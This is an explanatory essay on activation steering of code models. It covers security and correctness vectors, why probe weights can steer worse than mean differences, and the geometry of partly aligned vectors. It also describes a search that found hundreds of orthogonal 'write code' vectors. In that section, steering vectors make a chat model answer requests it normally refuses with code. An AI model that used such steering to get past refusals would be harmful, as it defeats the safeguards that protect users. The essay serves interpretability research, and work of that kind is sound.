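Most of Llama 3.1's gain came from more programs passing the tests, and little of it seems to come from better security. The share of passing programs that were secure only rose from 61.5% to 61.9%. A vector built for one property can evidently improve the score by improving another. In CodeLlama, fewer programs passed, but the secure share of those rose from 57.4% to 62.8%.

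A second benchmark, CWEval, adds Go and JavaScript, which were not used to build the vector. Steering raised the share of working and secure programs in all four models tested, for instance from 13.6% to 16.8% in Llama 3.1. These figures are averages over five languages, so they support transfer in general but do not show how well the vector worked in Go or JavaScript alone.

### Why the best classifier can be a poor steering vector

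Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared two vectors for code safety. They paired safe and vulnerable Python programs that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written for the same prompt, and averaged the activations over all tokens of each program. One vector was the mean difference in these averages between safe and vulnerable programs, and the other was the weights of a linear probe.

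They tested five kinds of flaw, with 51 to 70 questions for each:

- path traversal, where a user-supplied file name can reach outside the intended folder
- cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that another user entered
- code injection, where a program executes its input as code
- improper certificate validation, where a program skips the check on a server's identity
- unsafe deserialization, where loading a stored object can run hidden code

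The score is the share of correct programs multiplied by the share without a detected flaw. GPT-4.1 judged correctness, and a static analyser checked for flaws. The vectors were applied either to the residual stream at one layer or to a set of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component.

| Flaw | Unsteered | Layer: mean difference | Layer: probe weights | Heads: mean difference | Heads: probe weights |
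|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48.9 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 50.6 | 39.2 |
| Cross-site scripting | 40.7 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 42.4 | 43.4 |
| Code injection | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| Certificate validation | 38.8 | 55.7 | 45.0 | 49.8 | not tested |
| Unsafe deserialization | 20.8 | 42.9 | 20.2 | 54.0 | 42.9 |

The mean difference beat the probe in eight of the nine comparisons. Some gaps are only one or two answers, but the layer-level gap for deserialization is too large to dismiss as easily. In each comparison, both vectors used the same strength and the same layer or number of heads. If Yan and Yao chose these settings to suit the mean difference, the probe was at a disadvantage.

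A probe that classifies perfectly can make a worse steering vector than the mean difference. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is a security signal plus an effect of program length, and the second is the length effect alone. Safe and vulnerable programs have the same average length, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to isolate the security signal, so its weights lie along (1, −1), and steering in that direction also changes the length effect.

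Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the security signal and leaves the length effect unchanged. Adding the probe's weights, (1, −1), also raises the signal, but it lowers the second number, so the activation resembles that of a shorter program. The −1 cancels noise when the probe measures an activation, but it causes an unwanted change when a researcher adds the weights to one. The damage depends on how the later layers respond to length.

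A probe can also succeed at a place that has little influence on the output. Yan and Yao tested this by setting the output of one attention head at a time to zero. They measured

Δ = average change in [log P(safe program) − log P(vulnerable program)]

with each log-probability divided by the program's length. If Δ is negative, removing the head reduces the model's preference for safe code, so the head normally promotes it. They ran this test on the 256 heads whose probes classified best, out of 1,024. The rank of a head's probe had almost no correlation with Δ for any of the five flaws, and the most influential head was never among the top 60 probes.

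Testing only the best 256 probes may have weakened the correlation by leaving out heads with poor probes. But the choice of heads also changed the results of steering. Steering the heads picked by probe accuracy with the mean difference only reduced the rate of cross-site scripting flaws from 54.9% to 52.9%, while steering the heads picked by Δ with it reduced the rate to 17.6%.

Other work also separates reading from steering. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tests the two separately for code from diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes. It cites experiments by Roy and colleagues in which probe directions detected signs of false statements but failed to correct them. For detection in Gemma-2-2b, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) chooses directions whose strength differs between correct and incorrect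 programs, while for steering it chooses directions that are active almost exclusively for one kind.

The mean difference is not always the best choice. Hsu and colleagues found that logistic regression did better in one of their models, and the direction in *The Confidence Manifold* steered well even though it was fitted to labels. It is better to choose a steering vector by its effect on the text. The gradient direction, which measures the output's sensitivity to small changes, comes closer to measuring that effect than a probe's accuracy does.

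### Whether the more secure programs still work

Code can score well on security without working. To compare steering with prompting, Wendlinger and colleagues placed a comment about secure coding before each prompt. With StarCoder2, this produced a security rate of 81.7%, but only 19.6% of the programs passed their tests, and the model often wrote only comments. Stronger steering had a similar but milder effect on Llama 3.1, raising the security rate while reducing the number of working programs.

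In Yan and Yao's experiments, single security vectors similarly reduced correctness. Steering the most influential attention heads with the mean-difference vector lowered the rate of code injection flaws from 51.0% to 33.3%, but it also lowered the share of correct programs from 25.5% to 9.8%. For path traversal, the flaw rate fell by 5.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs fell by 18.6 points.

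They responded by adding a second vector for correctness. It came from pairs in which both programs were safe but only one worked, with about 400 pairs for each flaw. They added it to the heads that most influence correctness and gave it a separate strength. They call the combination DuoSteer. The benchmark has tests for three of the flaws, so its results do not depend entirely on GPT-4.1's judgement.

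| Model and flaw | Programs with a detected flaw (%) | Programs that passed all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, cross-site scripting | 54.9 → 3.9 | 86.3 → 78.4 |
| Llama, code injection | 51.0 → 37.2 | 43.1 → 51.0 |
| Llama, unsafe deserialization | 64.7 → 0.0 | 62.7 → 88.2 |
| Qwen, cross-site scripting | 27.5 → 2.0 | 78.4 → 74.5 |
| Qwen, code injection | 23.5 → 11.8 | 35.4 → 52.1 |
| Qwen, unsafe deserialization | 35.3 → 11.8 | 38.0 → 56.9 |

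The table does not give the share of programs that were both safe and working, but its other figures set limits on it. For cross-site scripting in Llama, at most 45.1% of the unsteered programs were both, because the rest had a detected flaw. After steering, at least 74.5% were both, even if every flawed program passed its tests. For deserialization, the share rose from at most 35.3% without steering to 88.2% with it. Steering therefore produced more safe, working programs for these two flaws. For code injection, the figures are not enough to tell whether it did.

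Yan and Yao chose the settings for these figures using the test questions, which favours steering. They also chose settings using 100 separate pairs per flaw and then ran the test questions with Llama. The product of correctness and safety, again based on GPT-4.1's judgements, rose from 40.7 to 75.9 for cross-site scripting, from 20.8 to 94.1 for deserialization and from 38.8 to 49.8 for certificate validation. It barely changed for code injection and fell from 48.9 to 42.0 for path traversal. This is the best evidence here that steering helps on held-out problems, though the effect depends heavily on the flaw.

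The angles between the vectors did not predict the side effects. Across all heads, the security and correctness vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a mean cosine between −0.16 and 0.08 for each flaw. In the influential heads, they were slightly opposed for path traversal (cosine −0.20) and slightly aligned for code injection (cosine 0.15), but the security vector alone reduced correctness by a similar amount in both cases. A vector can therefore affect correctness without pointing along or against the mean-difference vector for correctness.

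Yan and Yao added hints about likely flaws to the prompt. In cases where the hints turned a vulnerable program into a safe one, they compared the resulting change in activation with the security vector at the most influential head for each flaw. The absolute cosine similarity was below 0.02, so hints and steering moved the head's activations in nearly orthogonal directions, although both led to safer code. Other heads may have carried the effect of the hints, so the comparison does not establish that the two changes at this head are interchangeable.

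### Surface choices and program meaning

A surface choice is one that a reader can check without working out what the program computes. The language and library choices that Rahman and colleagues steered are surface choices, even when the vector overrode the user's request. Much of the security work also steers surface choices. The vector in the forum post *A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5* targets a flaw that arises when a program pastes a user's text into a database command. The usual fix is to put a question mark in the command and send the text separately.

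The post's vector came from 22 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. Adding it at layer 23 of a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised the share of safe completions from 33% to 83% on 18 prompts in several languages. But the model that judged safety had instructions to ignore other syntax errors. In a steered C# example, the command contains the question mark, but the code ends before supplying the value for it. Doubling the strength produced a long string of question marks. These results show only that the vector can control a pattern associated with safe code.

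The deserialization result is stronger because the programs also passed their tests, though the repair was usually local. In 71% of the training pairs for that flaw, the safe version replaced a dangerous function with a safer one. The vector may have changed little more than the choice of function, while the correctness vector and the model's existing skill kept the rest of the program working. A higher pass rate is evidence that steering can control what programs do, but it can come from fewer missing imports or unfinished functions as well as from better solutions. The same uncertainty applies to the gains on MBPP+.

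Type prediction provides the clearest evidence that steering can affect how a model uses program meaning. The correct type annotation depends on how the program uses the value, and one fixed vector restored many different correct annotations. If the effect holds on programs absent from the training data, recall of the original files could not explain it.

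## What a partly aligned vector does to the output

A steering vector that points only partly along the coding direction can still make a model write code if the vector is long enough. Most of its length lies in other directions, so the quality of the text depends on how the later layers respond to the rest of the vector.

### The push and the orthogonal part

Let d be a target direction of length 1. The arithmetic is the same whether d is a mean difference or a gradient direction. Any steering vector v is the sum of a part along d and a part v⊥ at right angles to d, so

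αv = (α‖v‖ cos θ) d + αv⊥

where θ is the angle between v and d. The quantity in brackets, the projection times the strength, is the push along d. The orthogonal part has length α‖v‖ sin θ.

A vector whose cosine with d is 0.3 needs 1/0.3 = 3.3 times the norm of a fully aligned vector to have the same component along d. Since the sine is 0.95, its orthogonal component is then 0.95/0.3 = 3.2 times as long as its component along d. At a cosine of 0.1, the vector needs ten times the norm, and nearly all of it is orthogonal to d.

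The numbers in the next table are illustrative, not measured. Here d is the gradient direction for code, α is 1, and the log-odds of code start at −6 and rise by 1 for each unit of push.

| Cosine with d | Norm | Push | Length of orthogonal part | Log-odds of code | Probability of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 2.1 | 6.7 | −3.9 | 2% |
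| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 19.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 23.3 | 7 | 22.3 | 1 | 73% |

The partly aligned vector makes code as likely as prose at norm 20, but someone who tried it only at norm 7 would probably conclude that it is unrelated to code.

The example assumes that the log-odds rise in proportion to the push and that the orthogonal part does little harm. Neither is guaranteed.

### Evidence that log-odds rise in a straight line

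The best support for the first assumption comes from yes-or-no questions rather than code. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, such as ones typical of a narcissist. They put up to 128 answered examples in the prompt and also steered with a mean-difference vector. Their formula for the log-odds of the answer that fits the persona is

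log-odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

where N is the number of examples and a, b, γ and k are fitted numbers, with k below 1. The steering term is a straight line in α, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve like the one in the table. The formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit very well, with an average correlation of 0.98 over five personas.

The straight line held only for strengths from −3 to 3 with three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 with the other two. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many prompts, so single prompts may deviate considerably. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

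A good fit also doesn't measure the angle between the vector and the gradient direction. The slope a combines the model's sensitivity, the vector's norm and the cosine of that angle. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 would fit a straight line just as well as an aligned one, but its slope would be 0.3 times as large.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a similar curve for a simplified model with no layers after the steering point. In that model, adding αv raises the logit of each token z by αM(z), apart from a constant shared by all tokens. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after texts with the concept minus its average after texts without it. If a token typically has probability 0.2 after code and 0.02 after prose, M(z) is ln 10, or about 2.3.

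Under these assumptions, the total probability of the concept's tokens rises with α along an S-shaped curve. The probability of most single tokens rises, peaks and then falls as probability shifts to the tokens with the largest M. The probability of "def" could therefore fall at high strength while the probability of code as a whole still rises, which is a good reason not to measure steering by one token. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models and had a language model judge the outputs, the curves for whole concepts were mostly S-shaped. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

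### How far 0.3 is from chance

Random vectors also have some component along d. In n dimensions, the squares of d's cosines with n mutually orthogonal directions add up to 1, so the average square is 1/n and a typical cosine is 1/√n. In 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation of a random direction's cosine with d is 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022, so a cosine of 0.3 is nearly 14 standard deviations from zero. The probability that a random direction has a cosine of 0.3 or more is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

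This baseline treats all directions as equally likely, but activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Two vectors computed from activations tend to share those directions even if they represent unrelated things. The uniform baseline is too lenient for such vectors because it makes an ordinary overlap look remarkable.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) estimates how many directions the activations use by running 200 prompts and counting the directions with more than negligible variation at three layers. The counts were 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If vectors varied equally along only 59 directions, the cosine between two random vectors would have a standard deviation of 1/√59 = 0.13, and a cosine of 0.3 would be only 2.3 standard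 deviations from zero.

These counts are probably too low. If each prompt contributed one activation, as the setup suggests, 200 prompts could reveal at most 199 directions of variation in any model. But activations also vary more along some of the directions in use than others, which makes chance overlaps larger. A better baseline would repeatedly shuffle the labels on the contrasting examples, recompute the mean difference each time, and count how often the resulting vectors reach a cosine of 0.3 with d.

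### The Jacobian and the gradient direction

A cosine matters for the output only if d is a direction to which the model responds. The Jacobian measures that response. It is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit rises as that number increases. For a small push,

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

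where J is the Jacobian at the activation h. It generally differs from prompt to prompt.

The gradient of the log-odds of code, g, combines the rows of J into a single list of slopes. The gradient direction is g divided by its length, and

change in log-odds ≈ α g · v = α ‖g‖ ‖v‖ cos(g, v)

The illustrative table sets ‖g‖ to 1.

In the toy model with the tokens "The", "def" and "Sure", the activation was (1, 2), where the first number is the logit of "def" and the second is the logit of "The". The gradient of the log-odds of "def" is (1, −0.88), which has length 1.33. Its second component is negative because lowering the logit of "The" also raises the log-odds of "def". The steering vector (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.75 with this gradient. At α = 2, the formula gives 2 × 1.33 × 1 × 0.75 = 2, which is the increase found earlier.

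The linear estimate can be wrong even along the gradient direction itself. Adding a vector of length 2 in that direction should raise the log-odds by 2.67, but it raises them by only 2.54. As "The" becomes less likely, suppressing it further raises the log-odds by less.

### Directions that leave the output unchanged

The null space of J contains the directions v for which Jv = 0. Suppose the toy activation had a third number that didn't affect any logit. The vectors (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 50) would then have the same effect, although their cosine is only 0.04. If the orthogonal part of a steering vector lies in the null space, it doesn't change the logits to first order.

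A vector leaves the whole output unchanged only if it lies in the null space. Being orthogonal to the gradient is a much weaker condition. In 2,048 dimensions, 2,047 independent directions are orthogonal to the gradient. A push along any of them leaves the log-odds of code unchanged to first order, but may still alter which program the model writes or break its grammar.

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this null space is large, but the Jacobian has far more rows than columns, so its shape does not guarantee a null space. They support the claim with their counts of the directions in use, which measure how much activations vary rather than how sensitive the output is. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the two coincide. A direction that ordinary text never uses could still strongly affect the output when a researcher steers along it.

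The null space also describes only small changes, because the error in the linear formula grows roughly with the square of the steering strength. A vector that has no effect at norm 1 may have a noticeable one at norm 20. In practice, whether later layers weaken a push along a direction matters more than whether that direction lies exactly in the null space.

### How later layers respond to random pushes

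Later layers weaken many random changes to an activation. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's activation near the start of GPT-2 Small towards random directions, keeping its norm constant. They then measured the KL divergence of the output from the original. With activations from real text, the divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, which is a change about 0.68 times as long as the activation itself. Random activations showed no such plateau.

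One suggestion is that the network may correct small errors. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions must tolerate some overlap between them, and suppressing small disturbances would help. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that a model that predicts well must give stable answers near real inputs, whatever its internal design. Under either explanation, a steering vector could have a moderate orthogonal part that does little damage.

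Heimersheim and Mendel found that uniformly random directions affected the output much less than random directions that matched the mean and covariance of real activations. (Covariance describes how much the activations vary along each direction and which numbers vary together.) But their comparison was flawed because the matched directions ran from the original activation towards another one, so each of them partly subtracted the original.

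Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by using the difference between two other activations as the direction. They perturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 Small on about 2 million tokens, with perturbation lengths up to 101. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The matched directions still changed the output more than the uniform ones. Differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between artificial activations with the same covariance.

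GPT-2 Small has many directions with relatively little effect, and a uniformly random vector has most of its length in them. This may explain how a long orthogonal part can be tolerable. But the result is an average, and Lee and Heimersheim found the pattern less clear in individual curves. Directions with relatively little effect may also still change the output somewhat.

Turner and colleagues steered a larger model, GPT-2-XL, with random vectors that had the same norm as a vector for anger. The text stayed about as coherent as without steering, but the random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. However, a vector computed from random text and scaled to a similar norm disrupted the text badly.

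The harm from a steering vector's orthogonal part depends on where the vector comes from. If that part is close to uniform noise, the later layers may weaken most of it. In a mean-difference vector, it consists of differences between real activations, such as those caused by topic or prompt length, and the model is more sensitive to these than to noise.

The effect of a designed steering vector can persist through later layers where noise would fade. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards particular kinds of question by adding a vector at layer 16. He tracked the result with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a large set of features, few of which are active. The steering strength that brought the features closest to the target stayed in a similar range at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31. Little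 of the effect carried over to the next token, though, so the vector has to be added again at each step.

### Normalisation reduces the useful share

Transformers rescale the activation before each layer and again before computing the logits. In the simplest version, they divide it by a multiple of its norm. A large steering component orthogonal to d increases the norm, so the rescaling shrinks both the steering component along d and the original activation.

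Suppose an activation has norm 20 and is orthogonal to both steering vectors. The aligned vector from the illustrative table, with norm 7, raises the norm to 21.2, so the share along d is 7/21.2 = 0.33. The vector with a cosine of 0.3 and norm 23.3 gives the same push along d but raises the norm to 30.7, so the share is only 0.23. Increasing this vector's strength cannot close the gap, because the share can never exceed the cosine of 0.3. This vector also shrinks the original content to 65% of its former size, compared with 94% for the aligned vector.

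If the activation has norm 50, the shares are 0.139 and 0.127. Raising the norm of the partly aligned vector from 23.3 to 26 makes them equal. The rule of multiplying the norm by 3.3 therefore works well only when the steering vector is short compared with the activation.

At extreme strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as α grows, the logits of a transformer steered at every position approach those produced by the normalised steering vector alone. Each later layer also normalises its input, so what it adds stays bounded while αv keeps growing.

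Vectors for 12 concepts, including coding, were tested at α = 200. With the coding vector, the likely next tokens included "robot", "automated", "widget" and "software". These words are about technology, but none of them would begin a program. A direction for the topic of coding can evidently differ from one for writing code.

### Long vectors and damaged text

Even a well-aligned vector worsens a model's general predictions. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering at a small strength increases the cross-entropy, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that really comes next, by about

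½ × (average variance of M) × α²

The variance is over the tokens the model would normally produce, averaged over contexts. The increase in loss has no linear term in α, so a very weak push barely raises the loss, but doubling a weak push quadruples the increase. On a million tokens of web text, all the tested models showed this curve around zero and levelled off at large strengths. Some of the increase is not damage, since a model steered towards code should predict prose less well.

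At a cosine of 0.3, the orthogonal part of a partly aligned vector is 3.2 times as long as the push. If it changed the logits as much per unit of length, and in unrelated ways, it would add about 3.2² ≈ 10 times as much loss as the push, because the added loss grows with the square of the change in logits. A partly aligned vector is therefore practical only if its orthogonal part changes the logits much less per unit of length than d does.

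Steering degrades the output more when the target is unlikely to begin with. In Morise's experiment, increasing α generally produced more questions of the intended kind but eventually made them less fluent. Fluency fell at lower strengths for questions about causes and about evidence than for the other five kinds. Morise suggests that the unsteered model rarely asks such questions, so it needs stronger steering to produce them. In the illustrative table, starting at −9 instead of −6 would raise the norm needed to reach 73% from 23.3 to 33.3, and the orthogonal part from 22 to 32.

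### Mean differences compared with gradients

A vector can have a low cosine with the mean difference and a high cosine with the gradient direction. In the toy C++ example, the mean difference was (2, 2, 0), where the first number tracked the language and the second tracked prompt length. If only the first number affects which language the later layers produce, the gradient direction is (1, 0, 0), and its cosine with the mean difference is 0.71.

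The steering vector (1, −0.5, 0) looks only partly aligned with the mean difference, with a cosine of 0.32, but its cosine with the gradient direction is 0.89. It works well because it points slightly against the part of the mean difference that reflects prompt length.

The mean difference and the gradient direction are 45° apart here, so a vector with a cosine of 0.3 with the mean difference can have any cosine from −0.46 to 0.89 with the gradient direction. If that cosine is negative, the vector makes C++ less likely. To predict a steering vector's effect, a researcher needs its cosine with the gradient direction, its norm, and the length of the gradient.

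There is some evidence that ranking features by sensitivity selects different features than ranking them by difference. Morise compared two ways of choosing features to steer a model towards harmless responses. One ranked features by how much their activity differed between harmless and harmful responses. The other used a derivative, which measures how quickly a small push moves the model's feature statistics towards those of the harmless set. The derivative often selected features that were about equally active in both sets. Of its ten most influential features, six responded to phrases such as "It's important" and had no direct connection with safety.

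With ten features and a fixed strength, the vector from the derivative also gave the best overall safety scores of the steering methods tested. But this was the derivative of statistics at one layer rather than of the output's log-odds, and a language model assigned the scores. The experiment shows that the two criteria can diverge, but it doesn't measure how much they would diverge for code.

### Thresholds and gated effects

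The gradient at the unsteered activation only describes how the output responds to small changes in that activation, so it may completely miss a behaviour that starts beyond some threshold. The plateaus in GPT-2 suggest that such thresholds are common.

One model of steering builds them in. It treats the layers between the steering point and a later layer as a collection of gates:

Δ(v) = Σ fᵢ(aᵢ · v) uᵢ + error

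Here Δ(v) is the change in the later layer's activation when a researcher adds v. Each gate i has an input direction aᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a function fᵢ. The gate applies fᵢ to the inner product of v and aᵢ, and the resulting number is how far the later activation moves along uᵢ. For refusals, the input direction might represent "this request is harmful" and the output direction "refuse". The error term covers effects too complicated for the gates to capture, and the gate model is useful only if that term is small.

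Suppose a gate leads to code, and its input direction is the target direction, with length 1. The gate stays closed until the steering vector's inner product with that direction reaches 5, and then its output rises by 1 per unit. A vector with norm 7 and a cosine of 0.3 has an inner product of 2.1, so it has no effect. At norm 20 the inner product is 6 and the output is 1. At norm 23.3 the output is about 2, the same as for an aligned vector of norm 7. The partly aligned vector can therefore match the aligned one, but its effect appears suddenly when the gate opens instead of growing from the start.

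This gate also has zero slope at the unsteered activation, so it contributes nothing to the gradient there. A researcher who compared a successful vector only with that gradient could find a cosine near zero and wrongly conclude that the vector worked in some unrelated way. Computing the gradient at several steering strengths would show where the gate opens.

The model also shows when the orthogonal part of v is harmless. Apart from the error term, v affects the later layer only through its inner products with the input directions. A component has no effect if it is orthogonal to all of them, whatever its strength, or if it stays below every threshold. But a large orthogonal part that overlaps with some input directions may open other gates, which could change the subject or break the text.

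The formula allows a behaviour to have more than one gate. One input direction might represent a request for a program, and another might represent text that already contains code. Both might lead to output directions that make code more likely. Two steering vectors could then produce code through different gates, even if they had no direction in common.

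## The search that found hundreds of orthogonal coding vectors

The hundreds of orthogonal coding vectors came from a search in two stages. The first stage looked for any vector that strongly changed the model's later activations, without using examples of code. One vector it found made the model answer in Python. The second stage looked for more vectors with the same effect, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

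### Searching without examples

To compute a mean difference, a researcher must already know which behaviour to look for and have examples of it. The method that Mack and Turner introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) needs only a prompt:

1. Choose an early layer at which to steer and a later layer at which to measure the effect.
2. Start with a random vector θ of a chosen norm R.
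3. Add θ to the activation of every token at the early layer and run the model as far as the later layer.
4. Measure how far the later activations have moved from their unsteered values.
5. Adjust θ by gradient ascent to move them further, keeping its norm at R, and return to step 3 until the movement stops growing.
6. Let the model answer with θ added, and read what it writes.

For a single prompt, the search tries to

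maximise Σ ‖zₜ(θ) − zₜ(0)‖ᵖ, with ‖θ‖ = R

where zₜ(θ) is the steered activation of token t at the later layer, and the sum runs over the tokens. A larger p concentrates the change on fewer tokens. The norm has to stay fixed because the search could otherwise increase the change just by making θ longer. Different random starts can end at different vectors, and the search can also force each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, which Mack and Turner found useful for getting a variety of behaviours.

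If R is too small, the text barely changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a value in between that gave fluent but different answers. Random vectors of the same norm usually only reworded the original answer. They hypothesize that later layers weaken the effect of most added vectors, so a vector that has a large effect must lie largely along directions the model uses, but they did not test this extensively.

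A commenter on their post objected that such vectors can push activations outside the range that real text produces. A vector may then show what a network can be made to do rather than how it normally works. The same objection applies to the coding vectors below.

Some vectors found with one prompt also worked on others. In one test, the prompt led a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to answer an arithmetic problem without showing its working. Seven of 32 vectors made the model write out its working, and one of them raised the model's accuracy on the same problem with other numbers from 11% to 63%.

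But the search can't be aimed at a particular behaviour. Mack and Turner trained a model to confuse addition with multiplication on certain sums, and could not find a vector that brought out this behaviour. Someone who wants a coding vector therefore has to run the search and see whether it finds one.

Requiring orthogonality did not guarantee different behaviours either. In another test, the researchers trained a model to answer some sums with a declaration of love for cheese and others with a hostile phrase. They then used an ordinary sum to search for vectors with different effects, and found 100 that were mutually orthogonal. In the base version of the model, two of these vectors produced the declaration about cheese and three produced the hostile phrase.

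### Copying the effect of the first vector

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, set out to find such vectors deliberately. He used the unsupervised search to get a coding vector θ₀ for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 numbers. He then searched for vectors that reproduced its effect:

1. Add θ₀ to the activations of a prompt at layer 8, run the model through layer 16, and average the layer-16 activations over all tokens. Call this average z(θ₀).
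2. Create a new vector θ. Training changes only θ, never the model's weights.
3. Add θ at layer 8 instead of θ₀, compute z(θ) in the same way, and measure its distance from z(θ₀).
4. Take one step of gradient descent to reduce the distance.
5. Remove from θ any component along θ₀ or along a vector found earlier.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, add θ to the list of found vectors, and start again with a new one.

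Step 5 is a projection. If u₀, u₁ and so on are the earlier vectors scaled to length 1, it replaces θ with

θ − Σ (θ · uᵢ) uᵢ

Suppose the only earlier vector is (3, 4) and a gradient step has produced θ = (5, 0). Scaling the earlier vector to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product with θ is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from θ leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is orthogonal to (3, 4) because their dot product is 9.6 − 9.6 = 0.

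The search applies the projection after every gradient step, so it can't move back towards a direction it has already used. The code also checks that the cosine between any two vectors is zero apart from rounding error. Once the search has found 800 new vectors, 801 of the 2,048 dimensions are unavailable, including the one taken by θ₀.

The distance in step 3 compares averages over the prompt's tokens, so two vectors can match by this measure while changing individual tokens differently. Jacob G-W still had to look at what the model wrote, because a close match at layer 16 also doesn't guarantee similar text.

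### From Python to refusals

The search produced 1,558 vectors before the norms of new ones began to fall towards zero, with nearly 500 dimensions still free. Presumably no direction in those dimensions brought the layer-16 average much closer to its target, so the best new vector was close to zero.

Jacob G-W calls all 1,558 coding vectors, but his own readings support a smaller number. He printed replies to a request that the model normally refuses:

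| Vector | Reply |
|---|---|
| θ₀ | Python class |
| 1, 2, 14 and 129 | Python classes |
| 893 | apparently JavaScript |
| 894 | starts as a refusal, then gives some Python |
| from about 1,032 | mostly not code |
| from about 1,300 | mostly refusals |

Most of the code was in Python, with some in other languages. The vectors became less reliable in the high 800s, so the title's "more than 800" is the better count.

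These replies look like code, but they are not necessarily working programs. The first new vector's program is missing a closing bracket, and the JavaScript has lines that would not run. The search does not reward correct programs, so the result concerns only whether the model answers in code, which is a much lower standard than passing tests.

Jacob G-W also started the search from vectors for other behaviours. One made the model speak as an alien species, and another made it pose problems in mathematics, physics or computer science. Each led to roughly 800 vectors that still had the intended effect. Since such different behaviours gave similar counts, the limit probably depends more on the model and the search than on anything special about code.

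### KL divergence and norms

As a second check, Jacob G-W measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities under each new vector and those under θ₀. For code, the divergence seemed to show where the vectors stopped working. It would not be fully reliable on its own, because a code reply can open with a class, a comment or a code block marker, and a change from one to another would raise the divergence even though the reply is still code.

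He later cautioned that the KL plots were slightly misleading. For the alien and science-problem vectors, they did not show where the intended effect ended, whereas plots of the norms were much more helpful. He suggested this was partly because code differs far more from ordinary English than the other outputs do, and partly because he measured the divergence only at the last token position, a very small sample of a reply.

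θ₀ had a norm of 7, while its copies had norms of about 20. The search didn't limit the copies' norms, but when Jacob G-W scaled them down to 7, the copies no longer made the model produce code, so at least some of the extra size was necessary. This fits the idea that the copies point less directly towards code and need a larger norm to have the same effect.

The ratio of 20 to 7 does not measure how much less directly the copies point, though. The search matched an activation and did not look for the shortest vector that produces code, so the original might still work at a norm of 5 and a copy might work at 12. Testing each vector at a range of norms would find the smallest norm at which it works.

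### Why averages failed until they were rescaled

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, asked whether a combination of coding vectors would also produce code. At first, combinations mostly seemed not to. The average of the first 20 new vectors produced a refusal, and the average of the first three produced prose. The average of the first two sometimes produced code, sometimes a refusal, and sometimes a mixture.

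A commenter pointed out that averaging orthogonal vectors makes them shorter. Suppose n orthogonal vectors all have norm a. The squared norm of their sum contains the square of each norm, plus the dot product of every pair. The dot products are all zero, so

‖θ₁ + … + θₙ‖² = na²

The sum has norm a√n. The average is the sum divided by n, so its norm is a/√n. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have norm 5, and their average, (3.5, 0.5), has norm 5/√2, or about 3.5.

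If each coding vector has a norm of 20, the averages that Jacob G-W tried were much shorter:

| Vectors averaged | Norm of the average | Length each vector contributes | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | code |
| 2 | 14.1 | 10 | code, a refusal or a mixture |
| 3 | 11.5 | 6.7 | prose |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1 | refusal |

The average of nine or more vectors has a norm below 7, and even individual vectors fail at that norm. This explains why the model refused when 20 vectors were averaged, but not why it wrote prose when three were, since the norm was still 11.5. The commenter also suggested that each vector's own contribution matters. In an average of three, each vector contributes a length of only 6.7, which would be too little on its own.

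Jacob G-W then multiplied the mean of the first n coding vectors by √n, which brings its norm back to about 20, and the model wrote code again. This counts against the second suggestion. When n is 9 or more, each vector contributes a length of less than 7 even after the rescaling, which would not be enough alone, so the vectors' effects must somehow add up.

The coding vectors do combine, provided the result is long enough. This requirement is hard to explain if they all share one coding direction, since plain averaging should preserve the shared component. The rescaled averages were also less reliable for other behaviours. Averages of the alien vectors kept much of the original style, but averages of the science-problem vectors only sometimes produced science problems.

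### One model and one printed prompt

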